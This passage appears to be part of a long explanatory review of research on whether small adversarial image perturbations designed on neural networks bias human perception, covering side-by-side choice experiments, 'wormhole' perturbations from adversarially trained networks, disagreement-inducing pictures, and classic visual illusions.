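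Experiment 3 uses the same perturbation in both versions, so the two have the same size and texture. The left-to-right flip is a stricter control than the upside-down one from 2018, because the left and right halves of a photograph usually have more in common than the top and bottom. But two perturbations with identical statistics can differ in how visible they are on a picture. The upright versions looked more distorted, so people might have picked whichever version looked worse. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this in a separate control experiment and found that judgments of distortion did not account for the choices.

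The design of Experiment 4 addresses the same worry. In alternating blocks, participants had to choose the more cat-like picture or the more truck-like one, and the pairs were of the same kind throughout. Someone who always prefers the more distorted, sharper or brighter picture will make the same choice whichever question is asked. They will therefore agree with the prediction for one question and disagree for the other, and average 50%. A score above 50% requires choices that change with the question. This makes Experiment 4 the best evidence in either study that faint perturbations carry something people associate with the target.

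The question is strange because neither of two omelettes looks like a cat, and participants may have understood the task quite differently. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. However, confusion alone should push the answers toward 50%, so it is more likely to hide an effect than create one.

The strangeness does make the answers harder to interpret. A participant might reason that cats are furry and trucks have straight edges, then pick the omelette picture that looks furrier without getting any impression of a cat. In a later summary, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. They cite research in which people use perceptual signals too weak to notice. If participants did the same here, a deliberate strategy was probably not the main cause of their choices,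 at least for the smallest image changes.

The instructions may also have biased the answers. Participants were told to rely on their own perception, but also that the researchers would compare their answers with those of a machine doing the same task. Some people might therefore have tried to guess what a machine would choose, as Zhou and Firestone explicitly asked their participants to do. But it is hard to see how anyone could have done this from images in which no pixel value had changed by more than two levels.

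Further checks make a statistical accident unlikely. The effect appeared for every target or pair of targets in each experiment, and it grew with the budget. It disappeared when Veerabadran and colleagues shuffled the data. It did not seem to come from a handful of unusual pictures in Experiment 4, or from especially conspicuous perturbations, such as a texture across a plain sky.

They also asked whether the pictures that swayed people most were the ones that most swayed a network they had not used in the design. The correlations were positive but low, at 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments. Low correlations are to be expected even if people and networks agree closely. Experiment 4 collected roughly 37,000 answers on 1,536 picture pairs, or about 24 per pair, so the measured preference for one pair will vary by about 10 percentage points through chance alone, which is more than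 the average effect.

### How much a two-point bias matters

All three experiments found a reliable bias even at a budget of 2. In Experiment 4, people made the choice the perturbation predicted on 52% of trials. A network not used to design the perturbations did so on 85.3%, nearly 18 times as far above chance. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) describes the human bias at this budget as 2 to 3% in the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. Sohl-Dickstein also showed the audience a pair of images at the same budget and estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the version perturbed toward "cat". That would be a 60 to 40 split, but it was based on a count by eye for one pair, and people could see how others voted.

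Inattention explains a small part of the gap between people and networks. Even if half the answers in Experiment 4 had been random, the rate for the attentive half would be only 54%.

A bias of two points is still measurable because there were so many answers. If participants saw the four budgets equally often, Experiment 4 collected about 9,300 answers at a budget of 2, which gives a standard error of about half a percentage point. Each person would have contributed only 24 of those answers, so the data establish an average across people but are too sparse to show much about individuals. The average could reflect very slight susceptibility in everyone or considerably more in a minority.

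Over a million choices of this kind, 52% would mean 520,000 in the predicted direction instead of the 500,000 expected by chance, so the perturbation would have tipped about 20,000 choices. Luck could not plausibly explain that difference, because a million fair coin tosses typically land within about 500 of an even split. A person who made 100 of the choices would go along with the perturbation 52 times on average instead of 50, but chance would vary that count by about 5 either way, so the person could not detect the effect. The paper's warnings about large-scale manipulation rest on this arithmetic.

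However, this figure does not apply to choices in general. In Experiment 4, participants choose between two versions of the same omelette picture, so the main content favours neither answer. When the main content of a picture does favour an answer, the same perturbation has much less effect.

A simple model gives an idea of how much less. Suppose that a choice depends on the evidence in the picture plus random variation that follows a bell curve. Moving 50% to 52% then takes a push of about one twentieth of the curve's standard deviation. If people name a picture correctly 99% of the time, the same push raises their error rate from 1% to about 1.14%, or 1,400 extra mistakes in a million. If they are right 99.9% of the time, it adds about 180. Real people also make errors by pressing the wrong button, which no perturbation would affect. And since Experiment 4 sets two perturbations against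 each other, a single altered picture may have less effect than the 52% suggests.

The available data on naming fit this view. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made relatively few errors when classifying single adversarial images, even at a budget of 16. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) likewise found that small perturbations from standard networks left people's category reports highly stable. These results are consistent with the 52%, because people still call the omelette an omelette, and the perturbation slightly affects their answers when a question gives them no other basis for choosing.

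### Whether the kind of network matters

If people and networks are sensitive to some of the same perturbations, the cause might be a similarity in how they are built. Most image classifiers of the past decade are convolutional networks, which are loosely modelled on the visual system. They apply the same small filters all over the picture and combine the results layer by layer. Self-attention networks are newer, and their design came from language processing and was not inspired by the visual system. They cut the picture into patches and let information from any patch affect how the network processes any other, however far apart they are.

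Veerabadran and colleagues compared the two types using networks trained on the same photographs and almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 86.3% and 86.6%. They first ran a version of Experiment 4, in which perturbations from the convolutional networks produced the predicted choice 51.5% of the time and those from the self-attention networks 52.5%. Both figures were reliably above chance, but the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.062). Some of the pictures influenced separate groups of participants, so the effect did not depend on one particular group.

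Experiment 5 compared the two types directly. It used two altered versions of the same photograph, both pushed toward the same target at a budget of 16. One perturbation came from the convolutional networks and the other from the self-attention networks. When asked which version looked more like the target, the 396 participants chose the self-attention version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance.

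That preference is surprisingly large. If people were choosing the picture with more evidence of a cat in it, it should be harder to choose between two pictures both pushed toward "cat" than between one pushed toward "cat" and one pushed toward "truck". Yet the bias in Experiment 5 was more than four times the 2.5 points that the self-attention perturbations produced in the other comparison. That comparison may have included weaker perturbations, which could explain some of the difference. People may also have chosen whichever perturbation had more visible structure. Experiment 5 lacks the second question that guards against this in Experiment 4, though Veerabadran and colleagues did check brightness and contrast and found no evidence of a difference.

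The researchers' own explanation is that self-attention networks tend to rely on shape somewhat more than convolutional ones do, and people rely on it heavily. On test pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the self-attention networks showed a shape bias of 46.9%, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional ones. The perturbations from the self-attention networks also tended to follow the outlines of objects in the photograph, and an edge detector found significantly more edges in them than in those from the convolutional networks.

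People's choices followed the edges, but only loosely. The correlation between the difference in edges and the preference for one picture over the other was 0.16, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.25, which leaves nearly all of the variation in preference unexplained. Edges are probably part of what people respond to in these perturbations, but much of the rest remains unidentified.

### Fine statistics and fragile features

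Veerabadran and colleagues argue that a resemblance between networks and the brain cannot be the main explanation, because two such different designs both produce perturbations that sway people. They point instead to the statistical structure of natural images, which both people and networks have learned from. Some of this structure is simple, such as average brightness, contrast, or the tendency of neighbouring pixels to be alike. Higher-order statistics describe patterns across many pixels, such as the way short edges line up into a contour or the way fur differs from bark. A network trained on millions of photographs will pick up many of them, and so will a person over a lifetime of looking. On this account, a perturbation toward "cat" faintly adds the statistics that go with cats.

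The flipped controls fit this view reasonably well, since the perturbation affects people less when it no longer lines up with the photograph. A brain-scanning study by Han and colleagues, which Veerabadran and colleagues cite, also found that the early visual cortex represents adversarial perturbations differently from random noise. The brain must register that difference for it to influence a person's choice.

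Ilyas and colleagues (2019) had already given a similar explanation for networks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that photographs contain faint patterns that help to predict the category, in new pictures as well as in the training set. Training that rewards only correct labels does not discourage a network from using these patterns. But a tiny perturbation can replace the faint pattern typical of cats with the one typical of dogs, and the network can then label a cat as a dog.

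In their main experiment, they perturbed training pictures toward other categories and labelled each one with the category the attack had aimed for, so a picture that anyone would call a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures, and it classified unaltered photographs well above chance. Since the visible objects mostly didn't match the labels, the perturbations must have contained information about the categories.

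This also helps to explain transfer. Networks that learn from similar photographs tend to find the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that works on one can work on another. Veerabadran and colleagues in effect extend the argument to people, who learn differently but rely on some of the same regularities.

The two accounts differ about what people can see. Shibani Santurkar, one of Ilyas's co-authors, told *Wired*, as quoted by MIT News, that the model isn't doing anything weird and people just "don't see these things that are really predictive". If the results at a budget of 2 are right, her claim about people is a little too strong, because they seem to respond to something in the perturbations even if they would not say that they see it.

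It is less clear what people are responding to in these perturbations. They might be sensitive to the same fragile patterns as networks, only much less so. Or a perturbation might consist mostly of patterns that mean nothing to people, plus a small amount of ordinary visual evidence, such as a hint of an ear or a whisker. Either would produce a small bias in the predicted direction. If the second account is right, adding more of what people already recognise would strengthen the effect, while the network's fragile patterns would contribute little.

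The shared-statistics explanation also rests largely on ruling out alternatives. Experiment 5 varied the network's design, but the convolutional and self-attention networks had learned the same task from the same photographs. What they have in common with each other, and perhaps with people, could come from the task of sorting objects into categories as well as from the images. A more direct test would train one kind of network on photographs with different statistics and check whether its perturbations still affected people.

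A shared sensitivity can be quite limited. Reznik and colleagues point out that perturbations may transfer between two systems because the systems partly correspond, even if their category boundaries differ. In their 2026 data, 17 robust networks judged pictures that the researchers had generated to make other networks disagree. On average, these networks matched an individual person's choice 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time on the same pictures and chance was 50%. The networks had therefore learned something that people use, but they were still well short of predicting people's choices.

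### Later work

Since 2023, researchers have mostly studied other kinds of perturbation. Bartoldson and colleagues contrast their results with those of the 2018 study, but they generated their images with an adversarially trained network, so they did not test whether small perturbations from standard networks bias people.

Nobody outside the original group appears to have published a direct replication of Experiments 2 to 4. In January 2024 the journal published a correction (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, *Author Correction*) that fixed the picture credits for one figure and added missing references. The participants' answers are public, so anyone can check the statistics, but a replication would have to collect new answers. At a budget of 2, the smallest used, distinguishing 52% from 50% with a margin of four standard errors would take about 10,000 answers. That is a little over 100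 people making 96 comparisons each, all at that budget.

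## The view that small changes can strongly redirect what people see

The slight biases described so far came from perturbations designed on standard networks. Gaziv and colleagues designed theirs on adversarially trained networks and got a far larger effect. People usually no longer named the object in the original photograph, and more than half of their answers could be steered to a category chosen in advance. The researchers call these perturbations "wormholes" because each is a short route from a picture people see as one thing to a picture they see as something quite different. If they are right, people seemed stable under earlier attacks partly because standard networks are poor guides to human vision.

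### The nine-category experiment

The networks were all versions of ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network. One was standard, and the other three had gone through adversarial training with Euclidean budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Images measured 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1.

Each network guided the design of both targeted perturbations and untargeted ones that only had to disrupt the right answer.

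The 119 participants worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen, rather than a mask, for another 200. Nine buttons labelled dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect then appeared in random positions. Participants could take as long as they liked to pick the best description.

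The nine answer choices make the targeted results easier to interpret. If a perturbation only degraded the image, people's mistakes could fall into any of the eight wrong categories. Someone guessing at random would choose the target about 11% of the time.

To measure inattention, the researchers mixed in ten trials per session that showed a blue circle or triangle, with matching buttons. They assumed that anyone who got these wrong was pressing at random on a share γ of all trials, and corrected that person's results with the formula

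corrected rate = (measured rate − γ/9) / (1 − γ).

The average γ was 4.9%, which would turn a measured 60% into 62.5%, so the correction makes little difference.

### What people reported

The network trained at a budget of 3 produced the most effective perturbations. With a perturbation budget of 30, its disrupting perturbations reduced the share of answers naming the original category to about 10%. Its targeted perturbations led people to choose the target 60% of the time. Perturbations from the network trained at 10 also changed people's answers reliably but had to be somewhat larger, while those from the network trained at 1 were much less effective.

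Three controls, one of which is random noise, show how unusual these perturbations are. According to the supplement to the published version of *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, people misnamed 11.6% of clean pictures and 13.4% of pictures with random noise of size 30. Each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the noise made no detectable difference.

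Perturbations from the standard network disrupted perception only very weakly and did not shift it toward the target category. The third control blended the photograph with a real picture from the target category. Two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 allows a mixture of roughly 77% original and 23% target. People reported the target no more often than they did for unaltered pictures. Adding a faint real cat to a photograph of a dog was therefore much less effective than adding a perturbation from the adversarially trained network.

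The effect did not depend on the particular photographs. People chose the target 51% of the time with pictures of the same nine categories from a different source, and 55% of the time with arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. The rate was highest, at 70%, when the pictures were made from static. That figure needs some caution because static contains no other object, so a vague hint of the target may be enough to decide a forced choice. Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures made from static were often unconvincing for some targets.

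The researchers also steered people toward choosing nine new animals, including koalas and octopuses, without training a classifier for those animals. They averaged the guide model's internal responses to 60 pictures of each animal, then designed perturbations that moved its response to a photograph toward that average. People still tended to choose the target, though less often than in the main experiment.

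The 2018 experiment had raised the possibility that people are vulnerable only when they see an image very briefly. Gaziv and colleagues therefore varied the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds, using disrupting perturbations with a budget of 20, and the disruption rate hardly changed. This makes brief viewing an unlikely explanation for the vulnerability, although the test did not include longer viewing times or targeted perturbations.

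Targeted perturbations still failed about 40% of the time. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that small changes can move most photographs into several wrong categories, but not into every one. The guide network may also have missed some small changes that would have worked. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a second adversarially trained network, so the guide network's sensitivities were clearly not identical to people's. It is a separate question whether someone who reports a frog has made a mistake or the altered picture now shows one.

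### How large a budget of 30 is

The experiments limit their perturbations in different ways, so the limits must be converted to a common measure before they can be compared. Dividing a Euclidean limit by the square root of the number of pixel values gives the maximum root-mean-square change, a kind of average change per value. Here that is 30/√150,528, or 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 20 levels out of 255. A limit on the largest change to any value also limits the root-mean-square change, which cannot exceed the largest change.

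| Perturbations | Limit as reported | Root-mean-square change, in levels | Euclidean size on a 224 by 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest | Largest change 2 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |
| Gaziv and colleagues, training of the best guide | Euclidean 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Gaziv and colleagues, viewing times | Euclidean 20 | 13 | 20 |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, largest | Largest change 16 | Up to 16 | Up to 24 |
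| Gaziv and colleagues, main results | Euclidean 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Elsayed and colleagues, wrong answer against right one | Largest change 32 | Up to 32 | Up to 49 |
| Elsayed and colleagues, neither answer right | Largest change 40 | Up to 40 | Up to 61 |

The budget of 30 is slightly above the largest one in the side-by-side comparisons and probably below the one in the 2018 experiment. Larger changes are therefore unlikely to explain why Gaziv and colleagues found a much stronger effect than the 2018 team did.

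Two limits that allow the same average change can still differ in how they let the attacker distribute it. If no pixel value may change by more than 20 levels, the attacker has to spread the change over the picture. A Euclidean limit of 30 would also allow a change of 100 levels in a patch of 44 by 44 pixels, about 4% of the picture, which might be enough to redraw an animal's eye. Gaziv and colleagues designed perturbations under both kinds of limit and found that the results looked similar. They judged this only by inspecting the pictures, but it suggests that the type of limit isn't the main reason for the effect.

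A perturbation of 20 levels is less than a quarter of the root-mean-square difference between two ordinary photographs, which is roughly 85 levels. But it is ten times as large as the perturbations used to train the best guide, and people could probably see it if they had the original for comparison. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers looked at pairs of pictures and said which one contained a perturbation, or that the two were the same. They were right 88.3% of the time at a limit of 16 levels and did no better than chance at 4. Those perturbations came from a different kind of attack, so the figures are only roughly comparable. A budget of 30 seems moderate rather than small.

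Gaziv and colleagues call the budget low because people tolerate random noise of that size, but this tolerance is a weak test of how near the category boundaries are. As in the argument by Ford and colleagues, only the part of the noise that points toward a boundary matters, and here that part is typically about 0.08. Random noise would therefore almost never reach a boundary at a distance of 10, although a well-aimed perturbation could easily reach it within the budget.

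### Why standard networks seemed to have no effect

Naming a single photograph is a much less sensitive test than comparing two versions of it, so the standard network's very weak effect need not conflict with the reliable bias that Veerabadran and colleagues measured.

In the bell-curve model from the previous section, a push that moves an even choice from 50% to 52% would raise an error rate of 11.6% to about 12.6%, and not all of those extra errors would necessarily go to the target. The nine-category experiment had standard errors of around three points, so it could easily miss an effect of that size.

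The standard-network perturbations were also not the strongest available. Gaziv and colleagues designed them on a single network, while Veerabadran and colleagues used an ensemble. Perturbations designed on an ensemble transfer better between networks, so they may well transfer better to people too.

A stronger attack on standard networks would probably not have closed the gap, though. Even with ten networks and a very brief display, the 2018 team's perturbations raised the error rate by only 4 to 9 percentage points more than flipped versions did. Perturbations guided by the best adversarially trained network raised it by nearly 80 points over clean pictures. The two experiments offered different numbers of answers and used different controls, but those differences seem unlikely to explain most of the gap.

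### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on the faint, fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, because those patterns repeatedly lead to wrong answers on the training pictures. An attacker then has to alter larger features to change the network's answer, and people are more likely to use those features as evidence too.

Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) describe such a network in *L-WISE* as having perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that following its gradient toward a category adds features to the picture that people also associate with that category. They tested this by running the attack in reverse, changing photographs to raise an adversarially trained network's score for the correct answer. In a task with 16 animal categories, people's accuracy rose steadily as the budget increased to 20. Standard image-enhancement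 methods did not help, even though they changed the pictures more, by an average of 26 to 106, depending on the method.

This result rules out one explanation of the wormholes, that the network had simply found an efficient way to ruin pictures, because ruining pictures would not help people name them. Talbot and colleagues also used the method to teach people to tell four kinds of moth apart, and in one kind the perturbation enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings. But Gaziv and DiCarlo also co-wrote this study, so it is not an independent replication.

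Brain data also suggest that adversarially trained networks are better guides to perception than standard ones. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used scans of people looking at natural scenes to study network-based models of brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. Targeted perturbations revealed brain-like directions of change in models built on adversarially trained networks, but not in those built on standard ones. Recordings from monkeys support the same idea.

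### Pictures on which networks disagree

Gaziv and colleagues say that adversarial training has largely closed the gap between networks' and people's sensitivity to perturbations. If so, one might expect the networks' category boundaries to lie roughly where people's do. Testing this requires pictures that the candidate networks classify differently. Ordinary photographs are little use because good networks classify most of them the same way.

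Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, built such pictures on purpose. They start from static and follow a gradient until network A sees a 7, say, and network B a 3. In its simplest form, the score they try to raise is

min { P_A(7 | x), P_B(3 | x) },

the smaller of the two networks' confidences in their assigned answers. It is high only when both networks are confident and they disagree.

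An adversarial example is a special case of this, in which a network's answer differs from the true one. When two networks disagree, the experimenter doesn't have to decide what an altered picture really shows. One or both networks must be wrong, and people's answers can show which. In the Zuckerman Institute interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte says that the researchers usually find all their current models wrong, though some less so than others.

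In the experiment on handwritten digits, 30 people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 820 pictures. Pictures that two networks without adversarial training classified differently often looked meaningless to people, unless one of the networks also modeled what digits look like. Pictures made with a network that had Euclidean adversarial training showed traces of real digits, and people's ratings tended to agree with that network's. The best predictor of people's ratings was a model that scores each digit by how well it could have produced the picture, but no model fully explained the ratings.

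Reznik and colleagues applied the same idea to their four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Searching pixel by pixel for pictures that divide networks often produces unrecognisable ones, so they searched among the outputs of BigGAN, which generates pictures of objects. They used all six pairs of networks and eight categories, including lion, race car and container ship. For each pair, they tried every way of assigning a different category to each network and kept the three pictures that divided the two networks most sharply, which gave 1,008 pictures.

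Sixty people each judged 168 pictures, choosing between two networks' answers for each one. Each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to set it against another network. The majority answer of the other nine people who saw the same picture matched a person's choice about 85% to 87% of the time. Even when participants said they were certain, the networks matched their choices no better than chance.

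The 50% average is less damaging than it looks. Every answer matches exactly one of the two competing networks, so the average over all four has to be 50%. The same is true of the answers people were certain about. However, the design did not fix how the matches would be divided among the networks. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, with some random variation, that network scored about 86% on its own pictures. None of the four networks came close with people's actual answers, so none of them can be an accurate model of how people categorize these pictures.

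Pictures designed to make other networks disagree give a fairer idea of how far off the networks are. On those pictures, the same four networks matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, much like the 17 other robust networks mentioned in the previous section. Those 17 agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, so the networks have about as much in common with people as with one another.

This weakens the claim that adversarial training makes networks categorize as people do, but it does not contradict the wormhole results. Reznik and colleagues tested networks trained against changes of at most 4 levels, and Gaziv and colleagues had found that networks trained with that kind of limit steer people less than those trained with a Euclidean limit. The pictures also differ. Adversarial training keeps a network's answers stable in a small region around each training photograph, and many of the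 BigGAN pictures probably lie far outside those regions, where the training does not directly constrain the network's answers.

Networks can sometimes predict which two answers people will choose between, but not which one they will pick. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated nearly 20,000 digit-like pictures that one network placed between two digits or that two networks classified differently. They asked 246 people to identify the pictures, allowing any digit from 0 to 9. For close to 80% of the pictures, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits. People split between the two on some pictures, and nearly all chose the same one on others. The image generator kept the pictures looking like digits, which probably helped limit the answers to those two.

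### How perturbations transfer when boundaries differ

A perturbation can push two observers toward the same category even if their category boundaries differ. Suppose a person and two networks, A and B, each decide between "dog" and "cat" by adding the values of two features. All three use the animal's outline. The person also uses facial expression, A uses fur texture, and B uses the background. Positive values count toward "dog", and the features can change independently.

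With a fixed Euclidean budget, an attacker moves A's score the most by changing outline and fur equally. The person responds only to the outline, so their score moves half as far as A's, and doubling the budget makes up the difference. This happens to match the factor of two that Gaziv and colleagues found between people and a second adversarially trained network, but the match depends on how much the example assumes the observers share.

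Suppose someone wants a picture that network A calls a dog and network B calls a cat. The easiest way is to make the fur more dog-like and the background more cat-like, and to leave the outline alone. Neither change affects the person, who goes by the outline and the face. Other people do the same, so they mostly agree with each other, but over many such pictures their answers match each network's about half the time. The same two networks and person can therefore produce both strong transfer and chance agreement.

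Real networks have far more than two features, but evidence suggests that much of what separates them from people is peculiar to each network. *Model metamers* are pictures or sounds built to produce the same internal response in a network as a natural picture or sound, even if they look or sound different. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* reports that people usually could not recognise metamers made from the late stages of standard networks, and that other networks tended to fail on the same ones. If the features that separate a network from people are mostly peculiar to that network, then pictures that exploit them should mislead it but not people or other networks.

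The example also suggests why the wormhole results probably understate people's sensitivity. An attacker who knew the person relies on the face could change the outline and face together and get the same effect with a perturbation half as large. Gaziv and colleagues also treat their figures as lower bounds, since a network that matched people more closely should yield smaller perturbations that work.

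## Was the observer fooled, or was the picture changed?

To say that a perturbation fooled people, we need a standard for the right answer other than the answers they gave. Suppose a perturbation turns a photograph of a dog into a picture that everyone calls a cat. We would naturally say that everyone is mistaken, yet if a painter had retouched the photograph until it looked like a cat, we would say that it now shows a cat and that the viewers are right. Gaziv and colleagues score answers against the label of the original photograph, but they put the word "errors" in quotation marks.

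### Four possible standards

The right answer could be the original photograph's label, the judgment of someone with plenty of time, the judgment of most viewers, or a measurable fact. The table applies each standard to the three kinds of experiment.

| Standard | Brief glimpse | Side-by-side comparison | Strong redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label | Fooled | No verdict | Fooled |
| Unhurried viewer | Mostly fooled | Not fooled | Unknown |
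| Most viewers | People who follow the perturbation are wrong | People who resist it are wrong | People who resist it are usually wrong |
| Measurable fact | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

The original label is the easiest standard to apply, because researchers know it before anyone sees the altered picture. It also correctly describes what was photographed, in this case a dog. But a large enough change to the picture makes the label wrong. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 130, the typical distance between two ordinary photographs, could replace the dog photograph with one of a cat, and the label would still be "dog". The label becomes wrong somewhere below 130, but we can't determine where from the label alone.

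The label doesn't help in the side-by-side experiments, because knowing that both pictures began as the same omelette doesn't tell anyone which is more cat-like. It is also of limited use in the part of the 2018 experiment where people had to call an airplane a cat or a dog, because it makes both answers wrong. The forced choice guaranteed a mistake, and the perturbation influenced which one people made.

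A viewer with no time limit can better judge whether a larger change altered what the picture shows. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* uses this standard to argue that people who answered differently after a glimpse had been fooled, because the perturbations generally did not change people's answers when they had no time limit. That seems right for the spider that people took for a snake only when they saw it briefly.

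The standard works less well for the picture of a cat that still looks like a dog after long viewing. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the cat's long white whiskers are still visible, and so is the edge where the top of its head met the wall, above where the dog's head seems to end. A viewer who notices these traces might call it an altered picture of a cat instead of a dog, so the verdict depends on what the viewer knows to look for as well as on viewing time. The researchers also caution that a perturbed picture that starts to look like its target may simply be getting closer to a real example of the target.

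In the side-by-side experiments, people could look for as long as they liked, so by this standard their judgments were correct. It is unknown whether people are mistaken under strong redirection, because Gaziv and colleagues did not test targeted perturbations with long viewing. If people studied the redirected pictures for a minute and still reported the target, they would not be mistaken.

Treating the majority's answer as correct leads to odd results. If 52% of people choose the omelette perturbed toward "cat", that omelette becomes the right answer and the other 48% are wrong. When most people call a redirected dog picture a cat, anyone who still sees the dog is wrong. A more serious problem is that most people can never be mistaken by this standard, although they sometimes are. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and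 Apparent Features*, asked 52 people about illusions made of simple shapes whose true sizes and colours were known. They were told to answer about the figure itself, however it looked. For 37.5% of the illusions, the most common answer was wrong.

A measurement can sometimes show that an observer is wrong, but measuring an altered photograph's pixels can't establish whether it shows a dog or a cat. Elsayed and colleagues note that the altered image probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any natural scene, and that it is philosophically difficult to say what a picture of no real object shows. They therefore write that future attempts to fool people with unlimited time will need a better standard than human labels.

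On this evidence, the brief-glimpse experiment did fool some people. The side-by-side experiments had a real effect on people's answers, but the question had no right answer, so those people weren't making a mistake. The strong-redirection pictures are better described as changed, at least until someone tests them with unlimited viewing. Participants had to choose the category that best described each picture, and "cat" may well be the best description of a dog that has acquired a cat's features. Gaziv and colleagues designed some pictures to combine two animals' features, such as a frog's and a bird's, in order to split people's answers evenly, and it would be strange to say that half of those people were fooled.

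The redirection result is still surprising because the change needed was so small. With the best guide network, people began to choose the target more than 10% of the time at a budget of about 9, whereas blending in a real photograph of the target took a budget of about 47. Even if nobody was fooled, the experiment shows that a picture of one animal can be much closer to a picture of another than people had assumed.

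### Three illusions with something to measure

Visual illusions make it easier to identify a mistake, because someone can check the answer with a ruler, a light meter or a clock.

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in short fins. On one line the fins fold back over the line, like arrowheads, and on the other they open outward. The line with the outward fins looks longer. Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?* by having participants adjust one line with a mouse until it looked as long as the other, with no time limit. The size of the illusion is the difference between the lines' actual lengths when they look equal.

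Another way is to show lines that really differ in length and count the wrong answers. *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (2025) reports that when the lines differed by 28% to 36%, people without special visual training chose correctly only 87% of the time, compared with 96% for visual experts. Some of the mistakes were probably lapses of attention, but the gap between the groups suggests that many weren't. The fins therefore seem able to make some viewers misjudge lines that differ in length by more than a quarter.

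The checker shadow, designed by the vision scientist Edward Adelson, shows a cylinder casting a shadow across a checkerboard. A dark tile outside the shadow and a light tile inside it are the same grey on the screen, but the one in the shadow looks much lighter. Bach's *Adelson's Checker-shadow illusion* includes a version in which a cover can hide everything except the two tiles, which then look equal.

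A simple calculation shows how large the difference in apparent shade can be. The light that reaches the eye from a surface is

light received = light falling on the surface × share reflected.

Suppose that 100 units of light fall on each tile in the open and 40 on each tile in shadow. A dark tile in the open that reflects 24% sends 24 units to the eye. A light tile in shadow that reflects 60% also sends 24 units. Someone who sees the second tile as lighter has judged the paint correctly, but would be wrong to think that more light is coming from that tile.

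In the rotating snakes illusion, stationary rings of repeated black, dark grey, white and light grey patches appear to turn. Atala-Gérard and Bach (2017), in *Rotating Snakes Illusion*, measured the speed of this apparent motion by having 19 observers cancel it. The observers moved their eyes back and forth between two targets near a ring and turned a knob that physically rotated the ring until it seemed to stand still. For the strongest patterns, this took a rotation of about one degree per second in the opposite direction, or one full turn in six minutes. When the observers then looked directly at the ring, they were surprised to see it moving.

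### Why knowing the truth does not help

People can measure the Müller-Lyer lines, accept that they are equal and still see one as longer. *Current Perspectives on Cognitive Diversity* notes that the illusion persists even after explicit instruction. This is probably because the brain processes that estimate length, shade and motion work mainly from the picture and change little when a person learns a fact about it.

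A popular explanation for why those processes go wrong is that they rely on assumptions that usually hold. The light reaching the eye never fully determines the scene, as the two tiles show, so the visual system has to guess based on what is normally true. An illusion is a picture for which a normally sensible guess is wrong.

The checker shadow fits this account well. People usually need to know what colour a surface is, not how much light it sends them, so it makes sense for vision to allow for shadows. The website of Adelson's laboratory, the Perceptual Science Group @ MIT, describes the effect as a success of the visual system rather than a failure, because vision did not develop to work as a light meter. The shadow's soft edge and the visible cylinder indicate that the darkness comes from the lighting, while the crossings where four tiles meet indicate that the pattern is paint.

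The same kind of explanation for the Müller-Lyer illusion is much more doubtful. According to the encyclopedia article *Müller-Lyer illusion*, the psychologist Richard Gregory proposed that the visual system treats the fins as signs of depth. Outward fins resemble the far corner of a room, and inward fins the near corner of a building. If two lines are equally long in the image but one seems farther away, the farther one should be longer in reality. This suggested that people who grow up among straight walls and corners should be more susceptible to the illusion. An older study of 16 groups seemed to support this, finding the illusion strongest among Americans and almost absent among hunter-gatherers.

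*Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) challenges this history. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* explains that the illusion still works with curved lines, and even with dots instead of lines, though neither looks much like the corner of a room. Researchers still dispute how much upbringing affects the illusion's strength.

One alternative explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion is that people judge each line partly by the length of the whole figure, including the fins. *Testing day* (Mundy, 2014) reports a test of this idea on 306 people. For five minutes, some practised attending to the overall shape of large letters made of small letters, while others practised attending to the small letters. The illusion was then stronger in people who had attended to the large letters and weaker in those who had attended to the small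 ones. This result fits the explanation, which needs no assumption about depth.

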